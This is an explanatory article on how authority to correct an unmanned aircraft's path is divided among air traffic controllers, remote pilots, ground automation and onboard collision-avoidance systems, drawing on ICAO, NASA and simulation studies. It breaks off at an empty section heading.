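# Who may act to correct an unmanned aircraft: authority among controllers, remote pilots, vehicle guidance and collision avoidance

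## The agents and the decision to be made

An unmanned aircraft flies with no pilot on board. The term covers aircraft from weather balloons to cargo aircraft that a licensed pilot flies from a station on the ground, perhaps in another country. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, calls an unmanned aircraft with a pilot at such a station a "remotely piloted aircraft". In ICAO's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft System (RPAS) Concept of Operations for International IFR Operations* (2017), the aircraft, the pilot station and the data link between them form one remotely piloted aircraft system, which regulators must approve as a whole because each part depends on the others.

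A corrective action is a change of path, speed or system state made to remove a hazard in flight, such as another aircraft ahead, a loss of engine power or a dropped link. In a conventional cockpit the pilot takes this action, sometimes on a controller's instruction. For an unmanned aircraft, the correction can come from an air traffic controller, the remote pilot, software in the ground station, the aircraft's own guidance or an automatic collision-avoidance function. These agents act from different places and on different data, and their corrections may disagree. The system's designer has to decide in advance which agent holds authority at a given moment, meaning the right to decide on a corrective action and have the aircraft carry it out.

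The question has become practical. On 31 August 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the company Elroy Air and the state of Louisiana completed a first remotely piloted cargo demonstration with a hybrid-electric aircraft, according to AirPro News' *FAA Completes First Remotely Piloted eVTOL Cargo Flight* (2026). The international rules are further behind. ICAO adopted operating standards for remotely piloted aircraft in April 2024, and they were due to apply from 26 November 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO issues annex on safe and standardised RPAS operations*. ICAO's Air Navigation Commission has since recommended delaying that date to November 2030, according to *Report of the IFATCA Representative* (2026) by Diotalevi, who represents the international federation of controllers' associations on the ICAO panel that drafts the standards.

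### Aircraft, ground station and link

The command link carries the pilot's commands to the aircraft and the aircraft's data back. When the aircraft and a ground transmitter are within each other's radio coverage, the link can run directly or through a network of ground stations. Beyond that range it usually runs by satellite, which adds delay. Only one pilot station controls the aircraft at a time, though on a long flight one station may pass control to another.

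*Functional Allocation Approach for Separation Assurance for Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, by Chatterji, Bulusu and colleagues, describes an arrangement in which the aircraft relays speech between the controller and the remote pilot. The controller speaks on an ordinary VHF radio channel. Equipment on board converts the call to digital form and sends it down the command link, and the ground station turns it back into sound for the pilot. The pilot's reply follows the same path in reverse. An instruction to turn therefore crosses the link once before the pilot hears it, and the pilot's command crosses it again to reach the aircraft. If the link fails ("lost link"), the pilot can no longer command the aircraft or speak to the controller through the usual channel.

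ICAO's panel has begun to check whether today's minimum distances between aircraft allow for this delay. Diotalevi reports no final results, but thinks it quite possible that remotely piloted aircraft will need wider spacing, especially around airports. That would contradict one of the panel's founding assumptions, that controllers would not have to treat these aircraft differently from any others.

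Only the remote pilot may send the aircraft commands, so a controller who wants it to turn has to ask the pilot. The computer that manages the aircraft's systems does not communicate with air traffic control, except that it can set the transponder, the radio unit that answers ground radar with the aircraft's identity and altitude, to a code that means lost link or a failure of the traffic-detection equipment.

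| Agent | What it can see | What it can decide | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Radar tracks and flight plans of the traffic in one sector, with computer forecasts | Climb, descend, turn, change speed | Instruct the pilot by voice or data message |
| Remote pilot | Displays that combine ground data with data from the aircraft, after the link delay | A manoeuvre, or a request for a new clearance | Send commands over the link |
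| Ground-station automation | The same data feeds | Whether a conflict is coming and which manoeuvres would solve it | Advise the pilot; in some proposals, command the aircraft |
| Vehicle guidance | Position, speed, planned route, state of onboard systems | How to hold the route; which pre-planned route to take after lost link | Drive the autopilot and engine controls |
| Collision-avoidance function | Nearby aircraft, through transponder signals and in some designs radar or cameras | An escape manoeuvre | Advise the pilot or steer the aircraft directly |

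The remote pilot is in a weaker position than the table suggests. Chatterji and colleagues point out that this pilot cannot look out of a window, feel vibration or hear the engine. The pilot may also have several aircraft to watch. *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, published by Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues at NASA in 2022, gives the example of one pilot near Fort Worth with four aircraft: one has just taken off, one is approaching busy airspace, one is taxiing at Waco and one is joining the traffic at a small airfield with no control tower. Each may use a different type of link, and the pilot has to talk to a separate controller for three of them while listening to the common frequency for the fourth.

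The NASA framework also has five agents, but in it the controller's software is a separate agent and everything on board is a single one. For the question of authority, it helps to treat the onboard systems as two agents, because collision avoidance is designed to take the aircraft off the route that vehicle guidance is designed to follow.

### Three layers of protection

Air traffic control provides the first layer, separation. The controller keeps aircraft a minimum distance apart, which depends on how well they can be tracked. *Sense and Avoid in UAS* gives a range from 3 nautical miles near airports with radar to 60 nautical miles between two aircraft at the same altitude on a North Atlantic track. Software projects each aircraft's path and measures the gap between the paths at intervals. When the gap falls below the minimum, the software tries other speeds, headings and altitudes until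 it finds conflict-free paths, then offers them to the controller.

The second is staying well clear of other aircraft. In a conventional aircraft, the pilot looks out and keeps a sensible distance, which the rules have never quantified. A computer needs a defined distance, so detect-and-avoid systems, the sensors and software that replace the pilot's eyes, draw a cylinder of fixed size around the aircraft and warn the remote pilot when another aircraft is on course to enter it. AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* reports that the company has flown such a system in scripted encounters around Hollister airport in California under an FAA contract. The system gives alerts and suggests manoeuvres, but the remote pilot still has the duty to avoid other traffic.

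Collision avoidance is the last resort when both have failed. Airliners carry TCAS II (the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System), which issues a resolution advisory, an order such as "climb" or "descend". The trigger is mainly the time to closest approach, which the system calculates by dividing the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed. It makes the same calculation for the difference in height and issues the advisory only when both times fall below thresholds that vary with altitude. If an aircraft approaches at a shallow angle, the gap can close so slowly that the calculated time stays long even when the distance becomes very small, so TCAS II adds a term that forces the alert at a set distance at the latest. TCAS II orders only climbs and descents, while ACAS Xu, a newer system for unmanned aircraft, can also order turns.

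These systems use transponders to coordinate the two aircraft's escape manoeuvres, so they cannot coordinate with a light aircraft that has no working transponder. In draft text published by Unmanned Airspace, ICAO's manual requires a detect-and-avoid system to find and track such aircraft too, using sensors on board or on the ground.

ICAO's list of layers is slightly different. It starts earlier, with the planning of routes and traffic flows, and puts separation by the controller and staying well clear by the aircraft side by side in the middle. It therefore leaves open which of the two takes precedence when both are active.

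### One encounter in four steps

Suppose an unmanned cargo aircraft is flying its cleared route when its sensors detect a light aircraft directly ahead, at the same altitude and flying towards it. In this illustrative case, the two are 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 250 knots, so they will meet in 115 seconds. The gap shrinks by almost 130 metres every second, and when it reaches 3 nautical miles, the smallest radar separation mentioned above, 43 seconds remain.

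Sakakeeny and colleagues divide the work of preventing the collision into four steps, which fit any agent, human or machine.

1. Acquire information: where both aircraft are, where they intend to go, and how well each can climb or turn.
2. Assess the impact: whether the paths conflict, how certain that is, how serious, and how soon.
3. Plan a solution: which aircraft should move, in what way, and within what limits.
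4. Implement it: send the instruction and fly the manoeuvre.

The same agent does not need to have the main role in all four steps. In the framework's simplest case, with one pilot per aircraft, a working link and plenty of time, the controller has the main role in the first three steps, and the remote pilot passes the instruction along. The aircraft has the main role in the fourth step "by necessity", because nothing changes until it moves.

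Chatterji and colleagues give a more detailed list of sub-tasks, in which the controller, the remote pilot and the onboard computer each check for a conflict and work out a solution, in parallel, from their own data. The fourth step includes only the pilot, who sends a solution up the link, and the computer, which flies one of its own. At 115 seconds, then, there may be three solutions to the same conflict and two ways to put one into effect. Chatterji and colleagues suggest cross-checking the solutions, which would expose a disagreement but not settle it. If the controller's plan is a left turn and the onboard plan is a climb, a rule is still needed to choose between them.

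### Ability, authority, responsibility, accountability

A rule of that kind has to distinguish four things that everyday speech mixes up. The simplest is ability, meaning whether the agent can do the task. Bhattacharyya (2016), in *Analysis and Synthesis of Allocations of Authority and Responsibility*, treats ability as a matter of degree that changes with circumstances, since an agent without the necessary information may be unable to do a task it normally does well. Lost link is the extreme case, because the remote pilot is still trained and licensed but cannot control the aircraft at all.

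A remote pilot can be able to make a manoeuvre without having the authority to make it. Boyd and Grimal (2021), both technical officers at ICAO, describe in *ATM integration* what happens when the detect-and-avoid display recommends a turn to stay well clear. The pilot could fly the turn at once, but may not leave the controller's clearance to do so and may only use the advice to ask for a new clearance. If the encounter gets worse and a resolution advisory appears on the same display, the pilot follows it without waiting for a new clearance.

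Responsibility is the duty to see that a task is done, and an agent can have it without authority. For example, the collision-avoidance function may fly the escape while the remote pilot remains responsible for ensuring that it works. Bhattacharyya notes that designers sometimes want this split because a second agent may catch the first one's errors. It creates extra work for the pilot, who does not know when the function will fail and so has to watch constantly. The pilot also needs the same information as the function, or its equivalent, and a remote pilot must receive all of it over the link. Bhattacharyya describes a consistent finding across studies that people are bad at this kind of monitoring. Sakakeeny and colleagues assign authority to the aircraft in the last moments but leave open whether the pilot should remain responsible for what it does.

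Accountability means being answerable for the outcome, in law or to an employer. Bhattacharyya treats it as part of responsibility, but the party that performs a task may not be the one accountable for its outcome. If an escape manoeuvre flown by the software ends in a collision, the software cannot lose a licence or pay damages. An inquiry has to turn to the remote pilot, the operator or the manufacturer, and the law determines which of them is accountable.

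### Two scales, and the older lists of tasks

How much authority a machine has is separate from how close to the aircraft the authority is located. Sakakeeny and colleagues use a different five-level scale for each.

| Level | From human to machine | From central to distributed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human control: a person does everything unaided | Centralised: the central agent does everything |
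| 2 | Shared: the machine helps, and acts only with a person's approval | Collaborative: the central agent works with others |
| 3 | Supervisory: the machine acts without approval and informs the person, who may step in | Delegated: the central agent hands the task on but can intervene |
| 4 | Automated: the machine acts alone and involves the person only when its own checks call for that | Distributed with oversight: the outlying agents have full authority, and the central agent steps in only at their invitation |
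| 5 | Fully automated: the machine never needs a person | Fully distributed: the outlying agents do everything |

"Central" is relative, because the controller is central to the remote pilot and the remote pilot is central to the aircraft. The same system can therefore be at one level in the link between controller and pilot and at another in the link between pilot and aircraft. The two scales also do not always move together. A remote pilot who dodges the light aircraft by hand, without asking the controller, is low on the first scale and high on the second. Bhattacharyya describes a proposal with the opposite combination, the Automated Airspace Concept, which is highly automated and fully centralized because a computer on the ground calculates trajectories and sends them directly to the aircraft.

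In their example, Sakakeeny and colleagues keep the controller's software at level 2, so that no machine on the controller's side takes over separation by itself. They call this a preliminary assumption. They allow the aircraft's onboard systems every level from shared control up to no human involvement. They have little choice about this, because after the link is lost neither the controller nor the pilot can command the aircraft, however much time remains.

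The older way to divide such work was the Fitts list, which sets out what people and machines each do well so that the designer can give each task to whichever is better at it. A cruder approach automates everything that technology allows and leaves the rest to the human. Bhattacharyya objects that the remaining tasks seldom make a sensible job, since they tend to be monitoring, with sudden bursts of work when the automation reaches its limits. Landry (2021), in *System Modeling to Identify Agent Functions in Complex Human-Integrated Systems*, finds no accepted method of allocation and doubts the usual fallback of having a person supervise the machine. A person is poorly placed to supervise a machine doing a task that the person can no longer do, and in studies that Landry cites, controllers' performance at finding and resolving conflicts fell steeply above about 1.5 times current traffic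 without substantial automation, and above twice current traffic with it.

Landry would still divide the work by relative ability, but only after breaking down the functions more carefully. Lists that assign each task to one agent are useful for deciding what equipment to build, but they don't suit the head-on encounter, where the right agent for a task can change. The controller may be the right one to "plan a solution" when the light aircraft is still 8 nautical miles away, and the unmanned aircraft itself when only a few seconds remain.

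## How the time left decides who acts

A correction helps in the head-on encounter only if it takes effect before the two aircraft meet. That gives a rule for authority, which an agent can hold only while

time to go > response time + manoeuvre time.

Response time runs from when the agent has to start dealing with the conflict until its command reaches the autopilot. Manoeuvre time is how long the aircraft then needs to get far enough off its path. Suppose the cargo aircraft needs 20 seconds to manoeuvre, and a command takes 60 seconds to reach the autopilot if it goes through the controller, 25 if the remote pilot acts alone and 3 if it comes from the automation on board. Adding the two times, the controller has to start at least 80 seconds ahead of the conflict, the remote pilot 45 and the automation 23.

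| Route of the command | Response time | Latest start | Gap between the aircraft at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the controller | 60 s | 80 s to go | 5.6 nautical miles |
| From the remote pilot | 25 s | 45 s to go | 3.1 nautical miles |
| From the onboard automation | 3 s | 23 s to go | 1.6 nautical miles |

The sensors pick up the light aircraft with 115 seconds to go, so the controller has 35 seconds to start the manoeuvre. The remote pilot can still start it during the next 35 seconds, and the onboard automation can start it during the 22 seconds after that. With less than 23 seconds to go, no agent can complete it.

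The rule leaves no time to recover if an agent fails. If the controller starts at 81 seconds and the remote pilot misses the call, 21 seconds remain when the command should have arrived, but the onboard automation needs 23. A designer who wants a fallback has to add the automation's 3 seconds to the other two deadlines, which become 83 and 48 seconds.

The result also depends on which event sets the deadline. If the aircraft must stay 3 nautical miles apart, the deadline comes 43 seconds before they would meet, which leaves only 72 seconds from the moment of detection. The controller needs 80 seconds and is therefore too late from the start, while the remote pilot still has 27 seconds to spare. Published figures are easy to misread because some give the time to the closest approach and others give the time to the loss of a minimum distance.

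On timing alone, the onboard automation could hold authority throughout, since it is always fast enough. The argument for letting slower agents go first is that quick solutions usually take less into account. *Airborne Tactical Intent-Based Conflict Resolution Capability* (Wing, Vivona and Roscoe) describes this trade-off in a NASA research tool that advises an airline crew responsible for its own separation. Given enough time, the tool looks for a route that resolves the conflict, causes no new one, avoids restricted airspace, stays within the aircraft's performance, respects constraints later in the flight and rejoins the original route. When time is short, a tactical function drops the last two requirements. A last-resort function uses only current positions and speeds, and tries to resolve only the most urgent conflict.

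The tool's time limits also differ between the two aircraft. The crew that has to give way gets a notice 10 minutes before the predicted loss of separation, must act from 7 minutes and gets the tactical function from 5. For the crew with right of way, the same stages come at 7, 5 and 4 minutes. The stagger generally keeps both crews from manoeuvring at once, so they don't have to negotiate. These settings are design choices that Wing and colleagues made for a planned simulation, not results.

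Fixed time limits are the simplest way to apply the rule. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control for Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) instead computes how long the aircraft can wait in each situation.

### NASA's proposed allocation

Sakakeeny and colleagues apply the same idea to a conflict between two remotely piloted aircraft. For each of three distances from the conflict, they give one agent the primary role, which they equate with authority, in each of the four steps. The aircraft always has the primary role in the last step, implementation, so the table shows only the other three.

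| | Conflict far off | Conflict nearer | Conflict imminent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pilot per aircraft | Controller | Remote pilot | Aircraft |
| A few pilots, many aircraft | Remote pilot | Ground-station automation | Aircraft |
| Lost link | Aircraft | Aircraft | Aircraft |

With one pilot per aircraft, authority moves from the controller to the remote pilot when the controller no longer has time to assess the conflict and pass on a solution. The pilot then relies on detect-and-avoid equipment, while the controller helps with information about other traffic. When the pilot no longer has time to react, authority moves to the aircraft. Ground-based sensors may still assist the aircraft if its onboard sensors are not accurate or reliable enough.

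A pilot with many aircraft may be slow to answer the controller, so the controller has to allow for that delay even when the conflict is far off. The proposal therefore starts with the remote pilot, who keeps the aircraft separated with help from software. As the conflict gets nearer, the pilot is too busy to predict and solve it in time, so the ground-station automation takes over, which it can do because the link still works. In the last stage even that automation is too slow, since its solution still has to travel to the aircraft.

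When an unmanned aircraft loses its link, the aircraft itself has authority at every distance from a conflict. The controller can move other traffic out of its way, except aircraft flying visually without talking to the controller and other unmanned aircraft that have also lost their links. The remote pilot can share information through other channels. Both can help less as the conflict gets closer.

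No trial supports these allocations yet, and Sakakeeny and colleagues do not give times in seconds for the three distances. They do not establish when relying on the remote pilot stops being safe, or how long the pilot can usefully supervise the aircraft after losing the primary role. They also list other factors for choosing an agent, including the uncertainty of the predicted conflict and the complexity of the task, but examine only time in detail. Giving the remote pilot authority over separation would probably also require new rules.

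The first row of the table also assumes that the controller is responsible for keeping the two aircraft apart, but that responsibility depends on the airspace. *Testing Operating Procedures for Large UAS with Detect and Avoid Capabilities*, by Bleakley and Sunil, describes how it is divided for large unmanned aircraft, which fly under instrument rules. In ICAO's airspace classes A to C, the controller separates them from all other traffic. In classes D and E, the controller separates them only from other aircraft under instrument rules, and the remote pilot has to stay clear of aircraft flying visually. In class G, the remote pilot has to stay clear of all other aircraft. If the light aircraft in the example is flying visually in class E, the remote pilot has the duty to avoid it from the beginning, and the controller's 35 seconds matter little.

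Another way to divide authority is to give it to the controller's own software when time is short. Homola, Martin and colleagues tested this in *Allocation of Functions in a Far-Term Air Traffic Control Environment*, using a simulation with conventional aircraft and two to three times current traffic. Six managers from US control centres and four retired controllers worked eight sectors in three-hour runs. When conflicts were three to ten minutes away, the software resolved most of them by itself, but left the controller any that needed a turn of more than 60 degrees, an altitude change of 2,200 feet or more, or a speed change of more than 50 knots. With less than three minutes left, it sent headings directly to the aircraft.

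The participants rated the acceptability of their role 4.33 out of 5. They complained about the last three minutes, when they wanted more control over the software. Much of the trouble came from climbing and descending aircraft, whose paths the software could not predict well. This casts doubt on using time as the only criterion, because an agent that acts quickly on a poor prediction can command the wrong manoeuvre. The head-on encounter begins with less than two minutes left, so under this scheme the software would handle it from the start.

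### How quickly remote pilots respond

NASA simulations provide measurements to compare with the 25 seconds assumed for the remote pilot. *SC-228 Inclusion of DAA Warning Alert for TCAS Interoperability* (Fern, 2016) reviews these simulations side by side for the committee that was drafting US detect-and-avoid standards. Remote pilots flew 37-minute scenarios with about eight encounters each, while also talking to a simulated controller on a busy frequency, answering chat messages and dealing with simulated equipment failures.

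A loss of well clear occurs when another aircraft enters the protected zone around the unmanned one. In the later of the two main simulations, the display gave a yellow alert when the system predicted such a loss within 75 seconds, and a red warning when 25 seconds or less remained. Fern measured the time from the alert to the pilot's first upload of a new heading or altitude. Each range below spans the mean times for four display designs.

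| | Yellow alert | Red warning |
|---|---|---|
| Alert to first upload | 18–27 s | 8–10 s |
| Part spent before starting to enter a change | 10–21 s | 4–5 s |
| Part spent entering the change | 6–10 s | 4–6 s |
| Manoeuvres with the controller's prior approval | 65% | 23% |

The assumed 25 seconds is near the top of the range for a yellow alert. After a red warning, a response of 10 seconds would move the pilot's latest start from 45 seconds to 30. Response time therefore depends partly on the display, and pilots respond sooner when they don't ask the controller first. Under the draft standard at the time, pilots were to coordinate with the controller "as time allows" and could otherwise deviate to stay clear.

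These numbers are means, so a handover at the last moment when an average pilot could succeed comes too late for slower pilots. The limit has to be based on the slower pilots' times, measured when they are as busy as they would be in service. The numbers also don't include any equivalent of the controller's 60 seconds, because timing started when the pilot was alerted rather than when a controller noticed a conflict.

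The earlier simulation shows why the pilot needs to know how much time is left. Its display had no separate red warning before the loss of well clear, so the same alert could appear with more than a minute left or almost no time at all. Pilots responded to it in 10 to 16 seconds on average, faster than they responded to the yellow alert in the later simulation. Yet slow responses caused 79 per cent of the losses of well clear for which Fern held the pilot responsible, compared with 13 per cent in the later simulation. When an encounter began with less than 15 seconds left, pilots waited for the controller's approval 47 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in the later simulation. The two simulations used quite different displays, so the added red warning may not account for all of the improvement.

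A third, simpler simulation tested the time budget almost directly. The encounters were short, the pilots had no other tasks, and the "controller" was a researcher sitting beside them. Pilots avoided a loss of well clear every time they had 55 seconds before it would occur. When the other aircraft suddenly accelerated towards them and left at most 10 seconds, they lost well clear in 99 per cent of encounters. Their mean response time in those cases was 7 seconds with a red warning and 11.6 seconds without it, which left the aircraft almost no time to move. Fern cautions that pilots in real operations would respond more slowly because they would have more to do.

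These measurements stop when the pilot uploads the manoeuvre, so they don't include the delay on the command link. A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up, takes at least 0.24 seconds to reach the other end. If the aircraft sends traffic data down and the pilot sends a command up, the two trips take about half a second, before any processing. That is small compared with a 25-second response, but it is a sixth of the 3 seconds assumed for the onboard automation. Chatterji and colleagues note that the delay can also vary, and a designer has to allow for the longest delay.

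An agent with too little time for a full escape can sometimes still increase the miss distance. Bleakley and Sunil describe a simulated encounter near Rotterdam in which an airliner descended by mistake towards an unmanned aircraft. The remote pilot received the first alert 18 seconds before the closest approach and immediately began a left turn without asking the controller. Under the time budget, the pilot had no time to act, even with the fastest mean response to a red warning. The airliner's own avoidance manoeuvre resolved the conflict, but Bleakley and Sunil calculate that the pilot's turn alone would have increased the miss distance from 0.3 to 0.7 nautical miles. The manoeuvre time in the rule is the time needed for a full escape, so a designer who blocks every late command also blocks partial escapes like this one.

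### A correction left to a person without an alert

Fern's pilots were watching a traffic display and had an alarm to prompt them. In a road accident in Tempe, Arizona, an automated driving system left the emergency to a person who had neither. On 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's experimental software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the last seconds before the impact in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

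| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar first detects Herzberg; the car is travelling at about 44 miles per hour |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The software repeatedly changes its classification of her, between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object |
| 1.2 s | The software identifies an imminent collision and begins a one-second delay |
| 0.2 s | The delay ends; the car sounds an alert and begins to slow |
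| 0.02 s | The operator takes the steering wheel |

With each new classification, the software discarded its record of Herzberg's earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent sudden braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to intervene in an emergency. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while the test software was driving.

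The operator had been looking down at a phone. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her distraction as the probable cause. They also criticized Uber for failing to guard against such inattention.

The operator had 5.6 seconds to respond if she was watching the road, but only 0.2 seconds if she relied on the car's warning, which is too little time for any driver. Only the software could act in the final second, and its design kept it from braking for most of that second.

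### One pilot with several aircraft

A remote pilot who has several aircraft may have to leave one waiting. Suppose the pilot can deal with only one conflict at a time and takes 25 seconds over each, and the manoeuvre then takes another 20 seconds. If four aircraft have conflicts at the same moment, the second needs 70 seconds in total, the third 95 and the fourth 120, which is more than the 115 seconds available when the sensors detect the conflict. This is a worst case, since several aircraft will seldom have conflicts at once, but it shows why a response time measured with one aircraft does not necessarily hold for five.

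The best direct evidence is more encouraging. In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operations*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues had sixteen pilots fly simulated missions with one, three and five aircraft. They had to supervise the aircraft, operate their sensors and stay clear of scripted traffic using a detect-and-avoid display designed for one aircraft. The pilots could still keep their distance from other traffic as the number of aircraft rose, which the study describes as surprising. But their efficiency at the missions themselves fell drastically, and they wanted automation to help with those tasks.

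This result is relevant to the middle column of NASA's allocation, where the ground-station automation takes over from a busy pilot. Pilots controlling up to five aircraft each seem to have protected separation by neglecting other work, so the handover may not be necessary for safety at that ratio. It could then be better to automate the mission tasks before the avoidance. However, the result provides little evidence about a pilot with twenty aircraft, or one whose neglected tasks include watching fuel or a failing link.

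Sakakeeny and colleagues also sketch a more flexible arrangement for their example of four aircraft around Fort Worth, this time with four pilots. The aircraft that has just taken off and the one joining traffic at the small airfield each get their own pilot. The other two pilots share the remaining two aircraft, with one in command and the other assisting. This takes as many pilots as assigning one to each aircraft, but it shows how an operator could shift attention to the flights with the least time to spare.

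### When the link is gone

When the link is lost, the response times of both the remote pilot and the controller become infinite in the time budget, so the aircraft has to act on its own to continue the flight, land, or end the flight in a controlled way. Chatterji and colleagues note that, depending on the design, the equipment for ending a flight might include a parachute and a way to release the fuel.

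Bleakley and Sunil describe a simulation in which a large unmanned aircraft lost its link while climbing out of Rotterdam. The aircraft set its transponder to the lost-link code, turned onto a planned route and flew to a holding point at its last cleared altitude of 3,000 feet. About 20 seconds after the failure, the remote pilot telephoned the approach controller, and they confirmed what the aircraft would do. A departing Boeing 737 then came into conflict with it. The 737's pilot ignored an order from the airliner's collision-avoidance system, as the experimenters had instructed. The unmanned aircraft descended automatically, returned to 3,000 feet once clear and carried on to the holding point.

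The run shows that the sequence can work under favourable conditions. The simulations used a single remote pilot, who knew about the planned conflict beforehand, and the aircraft's manufacturer paid for the research. Controllers wanted the aircraft to return to its approved altitude after an escape so that it would not cause a second conflict. An earlier round showed that operators need to plan the climb or descent to the holding point as well as the horizontal route, and to place holding points away from normal traffic.

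The aircraft in this simulation had less authority on board than the NASA proposal requires. With the link down, it could respond only through TCAS II, which acts late and only against aircraft with transponders. Its radar could detect a light aircraft without a transponder, but the equipment for avoiding such traffic sent guidance to the remote pilot, who could no longer receive it. The unmanned aircraft would therefore have flown on towards the light aircraft. ACAS Xu can issue orders against traffic without transponders, so an aircraft that flew those orders automatically could avoid such traffic even with the link down.

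## Calculating how long to wait for the human

A time limit sets the last moment at which an onboard manoeuvre can still save the aircraft. Until then, the aircraft can manoeuvre or keep waiting for the remote pilot, and the limit alone doesn't determine which is better. Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, calculate which is better for an unmanned aircraft whose link has a round-trip delay of 0.2 to 10 seconds. The pilot can send an escape manoeuvre, and the onboard detect-and-avoid system can fly one by itself. Separate software, called the allocation agent, decides which of the two has authority.

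### A map of waiting times

The calculation uses a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which each action leads to the next situation with a known probability. Six numbers describe the situation: the other aircraft's distance ahead or behind, its distance to the side, the difference in height, its horizontal speed, its heading and the relative vertical speed. Grouping each number's values into a few ranges gives 72,000 possible situations. In each one, the unmanned aircraft can either evade or wait, which means holding its course for another second.

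The other aircraft's movement in that second is unknown, so Tabassum and Bai draw it at random from a table of their own. The aircraft may turn at up to 5 degrees per second in either direction and change its speed by up to 10 metres per second, or it may change its vertical speed instead. Five turn rates, including zero, are equally likely, and the speed has a 20 per cent chance of staying constant. The aircraft therefore flies straight at a constant speed in only 4 per cent of its horizontal steps, much less often than ordinary traffic does.

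Each second of waiting then earns a reward, with distances in metres:

reward = 1 − the smaller of (1,220 ÷ horizontal miss distance) and (122 ÷ height difference).

The figures 1,220 and 122 are the limits for staying well clear. If the aircraft are due to pass 610 metres apart with a height difference of 61 metres, both ratios are 2 and the reward for waiting is −1. Evading always has a reward of zero, so it is the better choice for that second. If the height difference is 244 metres instead, the smaller ratio is 0.5 and the reward for waiting is 0.5. To select an action for each situation, the algorithm also counts the rewards from later seconds, but gives them less weight.

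The model stops as soon as the aircraft evades, so it does not account for whether the escape would succeed. To turn "wait" into a number of seconds, Tabassum and Bai add a further step. For each situation, they trace the possible paths to a loss of well clear and average their durations, weighted by probability. The resulting map gives waiting times from 1 to 40 seconds, mostly between 5 and 10. The times are shorter in head-on encounters than when the other aircraft approaches from behind.

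The waiting time is an average, so danger can come much sooner. A waiting time of 6 seconds could come from two equally likely paths, one lasting 10 seconds and the other only 2. The allocation agent therefore also checks a separate projection. It lets the aircraft wait only if the map allows at least 4 seconds, a threshold chosen to suit the link's delay, and the projection shows no loss of well clear in the near future. Otherwise the onboard system takes over.

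The map covers other aircraft up to 1,500 metres ahead, behind or to either side. In the head-on example, the light aircraft would come within that range less than 12 seconds before the collision, after every deadline in the time budget. Most of the waiting times are also shorter than the average response times NASA measured. The map can help when a command is already on its way, but its waiting times are seldom long enough for a pilot who has only just received an alert.

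Small drones may have no time for either. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon drones whose onboard sensors detect a collision risk at less than a kilometre. At the closing speed in the example, that distance is covered in less than 8 seconds. The paper compares ways for the drone to choose its own escape.

### What to do with a late command

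A command that was safe when the pilot sent it may be unsafe when it arrives. The allocation agent first checks it against the current positions and carries it out if it is still safe. If it isn't, the agent looks for a safe manoeuvre among those the onboard system can produce, in this order:

1. one in the same plane and direction as the pilot's command, such as a left turn;
2. one in the same plane, such as a turn to the right;
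3. any safe manoeuvre.

If the pilot ordered a gentle left turn, for example, the aircraft might fly a sharper left turn to make up for the delay. Tabassum and Bai call this blending, although the aircraft flies the onboard system's manoeuvre rather than an average of the two commands. The pilot's choice of direction may reflect information the onboard system doesn't have, and keeping that direction also makes the aircraft's behaviour easier for the pilot to follow.

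### Ten thousand simulated encounters

Tabassum and Bai tested the agent in 10,000 simulated four-minute encounters. A computer model of pilot behaviour, built by MIT Lincoln Laboratory from earlier experiments, stood in for the remote pilot. In the baseline, the onboard system took over whenever a pilot command was unavailable. The table compares three of the five test groups. The varying delay averaged about 5 seconds.

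| | No waiting, varying delay | Map, varying delay | Fixed 5 s wait, constant 5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions to hand authority to the onboard system | 87,153 | 10,278 | 10,229 |
| Pilot commands received | 793,529 | 921,993 | 924,574 |
| Available pilot commands overridden | 7,564 | 0 | 0 |
| Commands replaced by blending | 0 | 68,019 | 66,926 |

With the map, the onboard system took over 88 per cent less often and the aircraft received 16 per cent more pilot commands. Across the groups with blending, 84 per cent of the blended manoeuvres matched both the plane of motion and the direction the pilot chose, and the rest matched only the plane of motion. The average deviation from the planned route hardly changed. The percentages are based on counts of commands, about 92 per encounter when the map was used, so one decision by the simulated pilot may be counted many times.

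The table gives little reason to prefer the map to a fixed wait. The fixed wait did slightly better, but it had the advantage of a known, constant delay. A fair comparison would test the fixed wait with a varying delay, which none of the five groups did.

No encounter in any group ended with the aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 120 feet vertically of each other. When the delay varied, fewer encounters led to a loss of well clear with the map than without it. But the published probabilities imply that the aircraft were not well clear at about 0.019 per cent of recorded points with the map and 0.016 per cent without it. Fewer but longer losses would explain both results. The losses were mild by the study's measure of severity, and 98 per cent of the encounters with a loss involved a fast aircraft turning towards the unmanned one.

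Tabassum and Bai classify the risk as "remote" on an FAA scale, but their calculation doesn't support this. They divide the share of recorded points by the 667 hours simulated, so running twice as many similar encounters would halve the calculated risk without making flights safer. Dividing the number of losses by the hours would give 0.0015 per hour for even a single loss, which is "frequent" on the same scale. That figure would also be misleading, because the simulation consisted entirely of encounters, unlike normal flight.

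Another weakness is that the simulated pilot chose its manoeuvres with DAIDALUS, NASA's detect-and-avoid software, so the tests could not show what a human pilot adds by knowing something the software doesn't. Waiting gave the pilot more influence without causing a near collision in these encounters, but the tests don't show that this influence makes the flight safer.

### Taking over from a person who has not acted

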